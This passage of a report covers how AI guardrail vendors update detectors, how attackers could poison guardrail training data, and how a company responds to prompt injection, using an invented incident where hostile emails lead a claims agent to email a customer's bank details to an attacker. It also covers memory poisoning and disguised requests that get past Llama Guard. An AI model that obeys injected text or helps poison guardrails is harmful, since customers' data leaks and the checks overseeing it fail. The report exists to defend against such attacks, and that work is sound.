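The second part of the system is a data platform that keeps one record for each prompt. The record holds the prompt's labels, its scores from different detectors, the signatures it matches and its source. The prompts come from customers who permit it, public collections, translations and attacks generated by Cisco.

Background programs run these prompts through Cisco's current guardrails, the next versions and some competitors' products. When an analyst proposes the signature for the maintenance form, Cisco can quickly find which stored prompts the signature would flag. If they include a factory's real maintenance forms, the analyst can narrow the signature before any customer notices.

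To decide whether a flag is correct, Cisco labels each prompt by combining verdicts from several language models with human reviews, signature matches and any label that came with the data. Swanda and colleagues argue that if Cisco relied on one labelling tool, its detectors could do no better than that tool. Reviewers can't read every prompt, so the platform sends them a sample that favours flagged prompts, near misses and borderline scores.

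### Why a signature comes out before a classifier

Adding a signature changes the verdict only on prompts that match its pattern, while retraining a classifier can change its score for any prompt, including those unrelated to the new attack. Swanda and colleagues cite a McAfee antivirus update that locked up Windows computers in 2010 and a Sophos product that flagged its own updater as malware in 2012. A guardrail with a similar fault could block a bank's ordinary customer service.

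Each new signature goes through three stages. Cisco first scans all its stored prompts with the new set of signatures and compares the results with those of the previous set. It then tests the complete guardrail, including the new signature, on a large collection of prompts. Finally, it releases the signature gradually to customers, with a trial in shadow mode if the first two stages leave any doubt.

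For a retrained classifier or a change in how the detectors work together, Cisco follows a longer process:

1. Engineers add the new classifier to the code, which creates a new version of the guardrail.
2. They install that version in a test environment beside the current one.
3. They run both on a chosen set of prompts.
4. Threat analysts and the classifier's owners study the differences.
5. They adjust the signatures to correct any systematic errors, including false alarms.
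6. The new version runs in production in shadow mode.
7. Staff compare its detections with the current version's. If they can't use customers' prompts, they look for an increase in flags on synthetic or stored ones.
8. Customers move to the new version gradually.

This takes several days to several weeks, partly because small changes in the false positive rate are hard to measure. Suppose the old classifier wrongly flags 0.10% of harmless prompts and the new one 0.15%. On 1,000 harmless prompts, they would average 1 and 1.5 false alarms, a difference too small to detect reliably. On 100,000, they would average 100 and 150, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

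The signature protects customers in the meantime, but only against close copies of the original attack. The new classifier may also miss reworded versions, but it was trained on many variations.

### Why old versions stay in place

Cisco never alters a released version of its guardrails. It installs each new version beside the old ones, and a separate program sends each customer's requests to the right version. If the new version blocks a bank's ordinary prompts, Cisco can send that bank's traffic back to the old version, which will behave as it did before.

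This also speeds up testing. A given classifier gives a prompt the same score every time, so Cisco can reuse saved scores when it tests a new signature. Engineers can fix other parts of the product without waiting for the detection team to finish testing a classifier.

However, a protection Cisco has released may not yet cover a particular customer. A company that reads about a new attack should therefore ask its vendor which version screens the company's traffic and whether that version catches the attack.

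### Changing the rules without retraining

Cisco has since added a third way to update a guardrail. In a 2026 blog post, it announced that it is moving all its threat categories to written definitions of more than 300 lines each. A language model reads the whole definition every time it classifies a conversation. The definition also guides labelling and retraining, so a change to a rule affects all three.

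Customers can also write their own rules with a tool called Policy Studio. In Cisco's example, a bank's assistant may explain how a retirement account works but may not recommend moving savings into index funds. The tool tests a draft rule on the bank's past chats and groups the doubtful cases. The bank's compliance officer might then decide once whether comparing the past returns of different investments counts as advice, instead of labelling hundreds of chats.

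Editing a definition is quicker than retraining, but a small change in wording could alter the verdict on many conversations. It would make sense to compare the old and new definitions on stored prompts before release, as Cisco does with its classifiers.

### What Cisco has measured

Swanda and colleagues write that use in production has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but they publish no detection rates or figures for the time between a report and protection. Their account is good evidence of how Cisco organises the work but weak evidence that customers are safer, and buyers cannot use it to compare Cisco's speed with a competitor's.

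Cisco later published detection rates. When the AI company ML6 tested Cisco's guardrail on 80,000 Dutch prompts, it had a recall of 84% and a precision of 85%. In Cisco's own test, on conversations in nine languages, the false positive rate ranged from 2.3% to 5.8%. At those rates, the imaginary gateway with a million requests a day would raise about 23,000 to 58,000 false alarms a day.

Cisco expects a much lower false positive rate in real use, because 14% of its test conversations were attacks and real traffic contains far fewer. But the proportion of attacks doesn't affect that rate. It would fall only if customers' harmless conversations were easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test, which came mostly from real chatbot users.

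These figures describe the guardrail at one moment. To measure the update system, Cisco could sample newly reported attacks and publish how many its guardrail caught on the day each was reported, after a signature was added, and after retraining, with the date of each step.

### AdaptiveGuard: a guard that updates itself

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as Cisco's account, proposed a guard model that finds unfamiliar prompts and learns from them after deployment. It uses GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters, which is small enough to update with little compute.

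The researchers first trained it on about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts. For each new prompt, AdaptiveGuard takes a list of values from inside the model, *f*, and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average for one class, and *Σ* describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. With a single value, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose safe prompts average 10, unsafe prompts average 20 and the standard deviation is 2. A prompt with a value of 28 is nine standard deviations from the safe average and four from the unsafe one. AdaptiveGuard uses the smaller distance, 4, and treats the prompt as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a threshold.

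An unfamiliar prompt triggers an update. AdaptiveGuard keeps its original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This helps it learn the new attack without forgetting its earlier training. Retraining all the parameters instead gave an F1 score of 80% on ordinary prompts, compared with 85% with LoRA.

To show why guards need updating, Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% in plain wording, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways. They then gave AdaptiveGuard and Llama Guard examples of ten kinds of attack, one example at a time. AdaptiveGuard took a median of two examples to reach its best result, and 38 for the hardest attack. Llama Guard took a median of four, and 44 for the hardest. AdaptiveGuard then caught all the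 test examples of the median attack and 90% of those for the worst one.

But every example in these updates was a real attack, which will not be true in production. AdaptiveGuard's test for unfamiliar prompts had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8% on a set that was about half attacks. That implies it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. On the imaginary gateway, it would flag about 35,000 harmless prompts a day along with about 96 real attacks. If it learned to treat them all as attacks, it would soon block ordinary work, so something else has to check the flagged prompts before it learns from them.

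### Threats that look ordinary

AdaptiveGuard also depends on new threats looking unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on threats that had got past a guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Three used new disguises, and the others involved topics that the guardrail had not learned to recognise.

| New threat | Sangfor's guard before any updates (F1) | Sangfor's guard after the update for that threat (F1) | AdaptiveGuard (F1) |
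|---|---|---|---|
| Three new disguises | 58% to 84% | 97% to 98% | 93% to 94% |
| Help with gambling | 52% | 99% | 86% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61% | 99% | 70% |
| False claims about territory | 22% | 99% | 19% |

AdaptiveGuard did well on the disguises but never updated itself on the two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts read like ordinary questions. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so they had a reason to choose threats that suited Sangfor's system. Even so, the weakness follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, and a company would run into it on any forbidden topic that people discuss in normal language.

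Sangfor's system relies partly on its staff, who collect new threats from customers, their own tests and published research. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and staff decide whether each group is a threat. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

The harmless examples matter because an outdated guard can also block harmless prompts. Sangfor's guard flagged 67% of harmless prompts written as role play before its updates, and 1.7% after the update for role play.

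An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

Cisco's account lacks figures like these, but they don't show that Sangfor is faster. They cover the time from when staff begin to confirm a threat to when the new model is ready. They leave out the time before anyone notices the threat and the review before release, which takes up much of the days to weeks Cisco needs for an update. Sangfor's test for new models might also be looser than many customers want, since it can approve a model whose F1 score on an earlier threat has fallen by as much as five percentage points.

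### Customers' prompts as training data

Cisco, AdaptiveGuard and Sangfor all learn from live traffic, which at a company gateway includes confidential material. Cisco stores prompts only when customers allow it, and removes or disguises personal data where applicable. That may not be enough for a company, because a prompt about an unannounced takeover is confidential even without people's names.

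If a company refuses to share its prompts, Cisco can't check a new classifier against them before release, so that company is more likely to get unexpected false alarms. The company could instead run the old and new versions side by side on its own network and send Cisco only the number of prompts on which they disagree.

Privacy also limits outside research. Piet and colleagues built their collection from public sources because they could not get traffic from the companies that run chatbots. Sangfor's researchers, by contrast, published test sets they had built mainly from production traffic. Sharing such data helps other researchers, but a customer should ask whether its contract lets a vendor train on its prompts, and separately whether it lets the vendor publish them.

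### Wrong labels

Labels have to be more accurate than the detector they train. Suppose a vendor wants a false positive rate of 0.1% but has wrongly labelled 0.5% of a million harmless prompts as attacks. A perfect detector would appear to miss 5,000 attacks. A detector that learned to match the labels would score better in the vendor's tests but raise five times as many false alarms as the vendor wanted.

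People do not label conversations consistently, even when they have detailed definitions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave three people and three language models the same long definitions. The people's labels differed on 30% of conversations about non-violent crime, and the models' labels differed on 8%. The people tended to rely on intuition instead of the written rules, for example by flagging any death threat, even one with no identifiable target.

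Longer definitions also helped models agree with one another. Pairs of models disagreed on up to 66 in 1,000 real chatbot conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, but the more capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 in 1,000 when given the full definition. That is still more than the one error in 1,000 that a false positive rate of 0.1% allows, and models that agree can both be wrong.

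A cheaper method is to let a detector label its own training data. Piet and colleagues did this every week, which cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It worked because jailbreaks in 2023 changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of each week's new ones.

Self-training failed when the detector started with too little human-labeled data, because it then trained on its own wrong labels as if they were correct. After only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a detector that never retrained.

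A second detector can provide some of the missing knowledge. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system in which one detector checks prompts and another checks responses. If the response detector catches a jailbreak that the prompt detector missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for its next update, which an operator might schedule weekly or monthly. The system doesn't collect examples of attacks that both detectors miss.

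### Deliberate poisoning

Attackers can also send prompts to influence what the guardrail learns. For example, they could put the maintenance form's heading on thousands of harmless prompts, so that a retrained classifier associates it with safe requests. They could also write attacks that include a phrase a competitor's customers often use, so that the guardrail starts to block those customers. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so their good results provide little evidence about this danger.

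Poisoning can be hard to notice in an overall accuracy score. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes security-alert classifiers trained on data that wrongly labeled one user's malicious alerts as harmless. One classifier's accuracy was 82.7%, only slightly below the 86% of a version trained on clean data, yet it missed every malicious alert about that user. The clean version already missed 71% of those alerts, so the added damage would have been even harder to spot.

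One defence is to choose whose traffic to learn from. *WAPP* (2026) tests a filter that removes untrusted traffic before a firewall learns rules from visits to a website. A gateway could similarly give more weight to long-standing employees' accounts than to anonymous visitors, and limit how many examples any one account contributes.

Human review is another defence. Ming and colleagues have a person start each update because this makes their system harder to poison. Cisco's analysts write the signatures and review differences between versions before release. Reviewers could still miss an attack spread over thousands of prompts that each look harmless, so a vendor also needs a fixed set of test prompts that live traffic can't change.

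If poisoned data gets through, the vendor has to remove its effects. Cisco can return customers to an earlier version, but the bad examples will reappear in the next version unless someone deletes them from the training data. Sangfor trains each new model from the same original base model, so it can discard a bad update completely. AdaptiveGuard adds each update to the last, so its operator would need to save regular copies and work out which one predates the poisoning.

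## CoSAI's incident response framework: what happens after an alert

A vendor such as Cisco can use a new attack to build a filter for all its customers, but a customer that is hit still has to stop the attack, find out what leaked and tell the people affected. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how to do this. CoSAI is an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, and it based the framework on NIST's general advice for responding to cyberattacks.

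The framework has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident work. It also recommends a playbook for each type of incident, with instructions for recognising the incident, judging its severity, containing it, repairing the damage and informing people.

In CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on where the hostile text came from. If a user typed it, the company suspends that user's session. If it was in a retrieved document, the company filters or removes the document, so a recruiter who opened a hostile CV, for example, keeps their account. If it was in an agent's own configuration, the company takes the agent offline. CoSAI wrote the sample in CACAO, a format that lets software carry out the steps, but it needs some work before use. One of its step types is missing from the framework's own list of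 CACAO steps, so the software would probably reject it.

CoSAI assigns application-level filtering and incident detection to the organisations that use models, so a company with a gateway can't leave detection to OpenAI or Anthropic.

CoSAI offers no measurements of whether companies that follow this advice recover faster. One of its own case studies shows the risk of relying on frameworks. The US bank Capital One had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework before an attacker exploited a badly configured web firewall in 2019 and stole data on more than 106 million people.

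### What the gateway has to record

An investigator can use only what the gateway recorded before the incident. CoSAI lists twelve fields to log, including the caller's identity, the model's name and version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. The list leaves out the policy version and the guardrail's verdict, which every gateway record also needs. The framework separately calls for records of configuration versions and guardrail events. Here is an invented record from an insurance company's claims assistant.

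| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:09:12 | The order of events |
| Caller | The claims assistant's credential, from its usual server | Whether someone may have stolen the credential |
| Session | 7731 | Which other calls belong to the same task |
| Model and version | The version requested and the one that answered | Whether the provider switched models |
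| Policy version | 212 | Which rules and thresholds applied |
| Verdict and score | Allowed, 0.41 (threshold 0.5) | Whether the guardrail missed something, and how narrowly |
| Documents retrieved | Email 58213 | Where hostile text came from |
| Tools called | Claims search; email to an outside address | What the agent did and where data went |
| Text reference | A pointer to a separate store | Where to find the full prompt and response |

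The gateway sends each record to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the company. There, a rule can count injection alerts for each credential, and an analyst can compare the gateway's records with those of the mail server. The SIEM should also raise an alarm if records stop arriving, because a broken connection can otherwise be mistaken for a lack of activity. PayPal's first usage record lost entries, and no one was notified.

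For actions that bypass the gateway, the company needs logs from the machine on which the agent runs.

### Who decides

Suppose the claims assistant is now an agent that reads incoming email, searches the claims database and sends replies, and that the company has agreed in advance who makes each decision in an incident.

| Stage | Decision | Who decides | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this alarm need investigating? | Duty security analyst | Duty security analyst |
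| Triage | Is this an incident? | Incident commander | Analyst and AI engineer |
| Narrow containment | Revoke a credential, disable a tool or stop an agent? | Duty security analyst | Duty security analyst |
| Broad containment | Switch off a model? | Incident commander, after consulting the legal team | AI engineer |
| Investigation | What did the attack expose? | AI engineer | AI engineer and analyst |
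| Notification | Whom must the company tell, and when? | Legal team | Communications team |
| Recovery | Is the assistant safe to restore? | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Review | Has the company fixed the cause and added a test? | Incident commander | AI engineer |

CoSAI's example role table covers declaring an incident, investigating it, taking a model offline, communicating with outsiders and writing the final report. It has no row for narrow steps such as revoking one credential. The duty analyst can reasonably take these steps alone, because the company can reverse them within minutes and waiting for an incident commander could do much more harm.

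### From the alarm to containment

At 14:05, the SIEM raises an alarm because the claims assistant's credential has produced 36 injection alerts in five minutes, when it usually produces two an hour. When attacks are rare, a single alert is probably false, but a sudden jump in alerts from one credential is much stronger evidence that something has changed.

The duty analyst opens the alarm at 14:11 and considers four explanations.

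| Explanation | What the log would show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty detector update | A new policy version and ordinary-looking prompts | Return to the earlier version |
| A stolen credential | Calls from an unfamiliar address | Revoke the credential |
| A user attempting attacks | One user or session behind most alerts | Suspend that user |
| Hostile documents | Many sessions with text from the same source | Remove the documents and disable risky tools |

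The policy version hasn't changed, and the calls come from the usual server. The alerts are spread over many sessions, but every flagged prompt contains an email from the same outside domain. The analyst concludes that someone is sending the assistant hostile emails. She then searches for emails from that domain that the guardrail allowed and finds one. The assistant can read customers' files and send email, so the analyst rates the case severe and calls the incident commander, who declares an incident.

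At 14:16 the analyst disables the email tool before making forensic copies. CoSAI advises making the copies before containment, but copying everything first would leave the tool working for several more minutes, and disabling it destroys no evidence. The analyst then copies the agents' memory and current tasks, stops the agents and, at 14:20, revokes the credential.

Revoking the credential takes the whole assistant offline, so claims handlers have to write their own letters for the rest of the day. The analyst accepts this because at least one email got past the guardrail and nobody yet knows what it did. The commander leaves the model running because other applications depend on it and the same emails might also work on a replacement model.

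Stopping an agent partway through a task can take more than revoking its credential. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He wants companies to treat models like powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, and to keep the controls outside the model. Microsoft sells security products and stands to gain if companies take this advice, but the advice suits this incident well.

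After the analyst revokes the credential, the agents can no longer call the model, but any programs they have already started keep running. The company needs a second switch, on the machine itself, that ends those programs and cuts their network connections. Neither switch should depend on the agent following an instruction to stop.

An emergency stop can also leave work half done. Some customers may have received a letter that isn't recorded in their claims file, so staff need the log of tool calls to find and correct those files.

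### Finding what leaked and telling people

The AI engineer searches for every request that contained an email from the hostile domain, whether or not the guardrail flagged it. Between 14:00 and 14:20 the assistant processed 150 such emails. The guardrail blocked 144, and six reached the model. Five of those had no effect. The sixth, at 14:09, made the agent look up a customer's claim and email the details, including a bank account number, to the attacker.

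The guardrail caught 96% of the emails, but a customer's data still leaked four minutes after the alarm went off and two minutes before anyone opened it. A rule that automatically disabled the email tool after 20 alerts in five minutes would have prevented the leak. But anyone could then disable the tool by sending 20 hostile emails, so the rule suits only tools that the company can do without for about an hour.

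The engineer must also check whether the attack left anything behind. One of CoSAI's case studies describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary-looking queries to make an agent store false reasoning in its memory. In one test, a medical agent later retrieved such a record and recommended treatment for the wrong reasons. If the claims assistant keeps notes between tasks, a hostile email could have planted an instruction in them, and the attack would resume as soon as the assistant received a new credential. The engineer examines the copy of the memory and clears the original.

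An AI tool would summarise the 150 emails more quickly, but it should run in isolation, without access to company data or the ability to send anything. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and the evidence here is text written to hijack a model.

The legal team decides whom to notify. The customer needs to know that an attacker has their bank details, and the company may have to inform a data protection authority and its financial regulator. CoSAI points out that all 50 US states have their own breach laws, while the EU has separate rules for personal data, financial institutions and critical infrastructure. The notification deadlines differ, so the legal team should have a list of them before an incident. The company can also remove any personal data from the six emails and send them to its guardrail vendor, which can use them to improve its filters.

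### A repair and a test that stays

The underlying fault is that the assistant could send a customer's details to any address. A new filter rule would stop only close copies of the six emails, so the engineer changes the email tool to send only to the address in the claims file, which the assistant can't edit. The commander then restores the assistant in stages, as CoSAI recommends. It first returns with a new credential and no email tool. For the following week, a claims handler approves each message before it goes out.

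The engineer also adds a permanent test that sends the six emails, and reworded versions of them, to a copy of the assistant that has an invented customer's file. The test fails if the assistant sends any message to an address that isn't in the file. The company runs the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the email tool or the gateway's policy.

Part of the test has to run with the guardrail switched off. Otherwise the new filter rule would block the emails, and nobody would notice if a later update removed the limit on addresses. The test also has to run many times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If an attack works one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, while the chance that 30 runs all miss it is 4%.

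CoSAI recommends holding a blameless review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident and giving each action an owner and a deadline. The commander should close an action only after checking that someone has completed it, because staff can miss a step, as LiteLLM's did when they forgot to revoke a master key.

### How much text to keep

The engineer could establish what leaked because the company had kept the full text of the assistant's prompts and responses. The other fields in the record would have shown that the agent searched the claims database and sent an email, but perhaps not what the email contained. CoSAI recommends keeping system prompts, user prompts, settings and raw outputs. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the prompt to recover an output, since the model may produce a different one.

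However, a store of full text would also be valuable to a thief, and LiteLLM's logging fault shows that credentials can end up in logs by accident. Storage space is a smaller problem. At about four characters a token, PayPal's 200 billion tokens a day would take up roughly 800 gigabytes, or about 150 terabytes over six months, before compression.

One compromise is to keep the records without text for a long time and keep the text for perhaps 30 days in a separate encrypted store that two people must unlock together. The company can keep text longer for requests that were flagged or in which an agent used a risky tool. The rule about tools matters more because the guardrail didn't flag the request that leaked data in the invented incident.

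The disadvantage is that companies often discover attacks late. If the company had discovered this one after three months, the text of the six emails might have been gone. The gateway can reduce that problem by storing a fingerprint calculated from the contents of each retrieved document. An investigator who later obtained one of the hostile emails from the mail server could then find every request that included an exact copy of it.

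### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs. Its rules on logs and serious incidents apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. A system that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but a claims assistant that drafts letters probably isn't.

The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its "provider", which may not be the company that supplies the model behind the gateway. An organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". If the insurance company built its own hiring assistant on an OpenAI model, it would normally be both.

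In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended dates depend on the kind of system, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system able to log events automatically | Developer | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
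| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Developer and deployer | The same dates |
| Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and tell the developer and the authorities | Deployer | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Developer | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The last date is uncertain in practice. The reporting duty is outside the postponed chapter, so as written it already applies. But the rules for which systems count as high-risk are in that chapter, so it is unclear who, if anyone, has to report before December 2027. A company with a likely high-risk system should ask a lawyer now.

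*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but other laws, especially on personal data, can change this period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Because the requirement covers automatically generated logs, a company may be able to meet it without keeping every conversation in full, but the company should confirm this for each system.

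Under the Commission's *Article 73*, the developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is part of a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete if a full one follows. A deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the developer immediately. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the Commission's 2025 draft guidance passes the reporting duty to the deployer if the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours.

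A data leak could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations in financial services as an example. The leak could also require separate reports under data protection and financial rules, even if the AI system is not high-risk.

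Article 73 also requires a developer investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Because the rule concerns investigations, it probably doesn't prevent an emergency step such as revoking a credential. But it could cover an engineer who changes the system prompt to see whether the attack still works, so the engineer should run that test on a copy.

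### Looking for attacks the guardrail missed

The claims incident was discovered because the guardrail blocked 144 emails. If the attacker had sent only the one that worked, there would have been no alert. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection ends if the detector finds nothing. A company that learns only from blocked requests will get better at catching the attacks it already catches, but it will have no information about the ones it misses.

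Part of the answer is to read a random sample of the requests the guardrail allowed. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the million requests that pass through in a day and find no attack. If a share *p* of the allowed requests were attacks, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The company can therefore say only, with 95% confidence, that there were no more than about 1,000 attacks in the million. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because the limit on the attack rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

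| Requests read, with no attack found | Missed attacks still possible in a million | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | about 10 | 2,500 hours |

This leaves the guardrail's recall almost unknown. If it caught 95 real attacks that day and missed none, its recall was 100%. If it missed 1,000, its recall was about 9%. A clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with both. The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they read, and if they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to about 1,250 in a million.

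Reviewers can learn more from a sample that concentrates on risky traffic. Suppose 20,000 of the day's requests combined text from outside the company with a tool that could send data out. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and found no attacks, there would probably be no more than about 20 attacks among the 20,000. CoSAI recommends sampling high-risk operations in this way. The company should still read a few of the other requests, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong.

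Staff can also slip harmless imitation attacks into the sample to check whether reviewers notice them. Complaints may reveal attacks that no detector flagged, such as when a customer asks why the company emailed their claim details to a stranger.

### Measuring whether the loop works

To measure how much of its model traffic the gateway covers, the company can compare the number of requests the gateway screened with the number on its providers' invoices. If the gateway screened 1,000,000 and the invoices show 1,250,000, coverage is 80%, and some applications are calling models directly. Neither number includes requests from employees' personal accounts or assistants built into purchased software, so true coverage is lower.

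In the invented incident, the SIEM raised an alarm five minutes after the first hostile email, but it took 11 minutes for a person to look. A company should record both figures when it measures time to detect. It should also expect its average to rise when it starts sampling allowed traffic, because it will begin to find attacks that happened months earlier. The average leaves out attacks that nobody finds, so a company that never looks for them can still report a very low one.

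The analyst disabled the email tool 11 minutes after the alarm and revoked the credential four minutes later. The **time to contain** the email tool matters more here because the leak went through it. Targets for time to contain can encourage analysts to shut things down too readily, so the company should also count how often it stopped an application without good reason.

The company should count repeat incidents by cause. If another attacker makes the assistant email a stranger, the incident is a repeat even if the wording is completely different, because the repair to the email tool has failed. The company can also track how many closed incidents have a permanent test and whether those tests still pass.

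**Red-team tests.** A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. CoSAI recommends red-team exercises, quarterly discussions of imagined incidents, and practical drills that time the response. Testers should know how the guardrails work and adapt their attacks to them, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The company should record how often the testers got data out and how often the security team noticed them. To support a claim that such attackers succeed in at most one attempt in 100, it would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes.

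Some drills should use the emergency stop on a real agent working with synthetic data. At least one of these should take place at night, when the duty analyst may be the only person available who knows how to use the stop.
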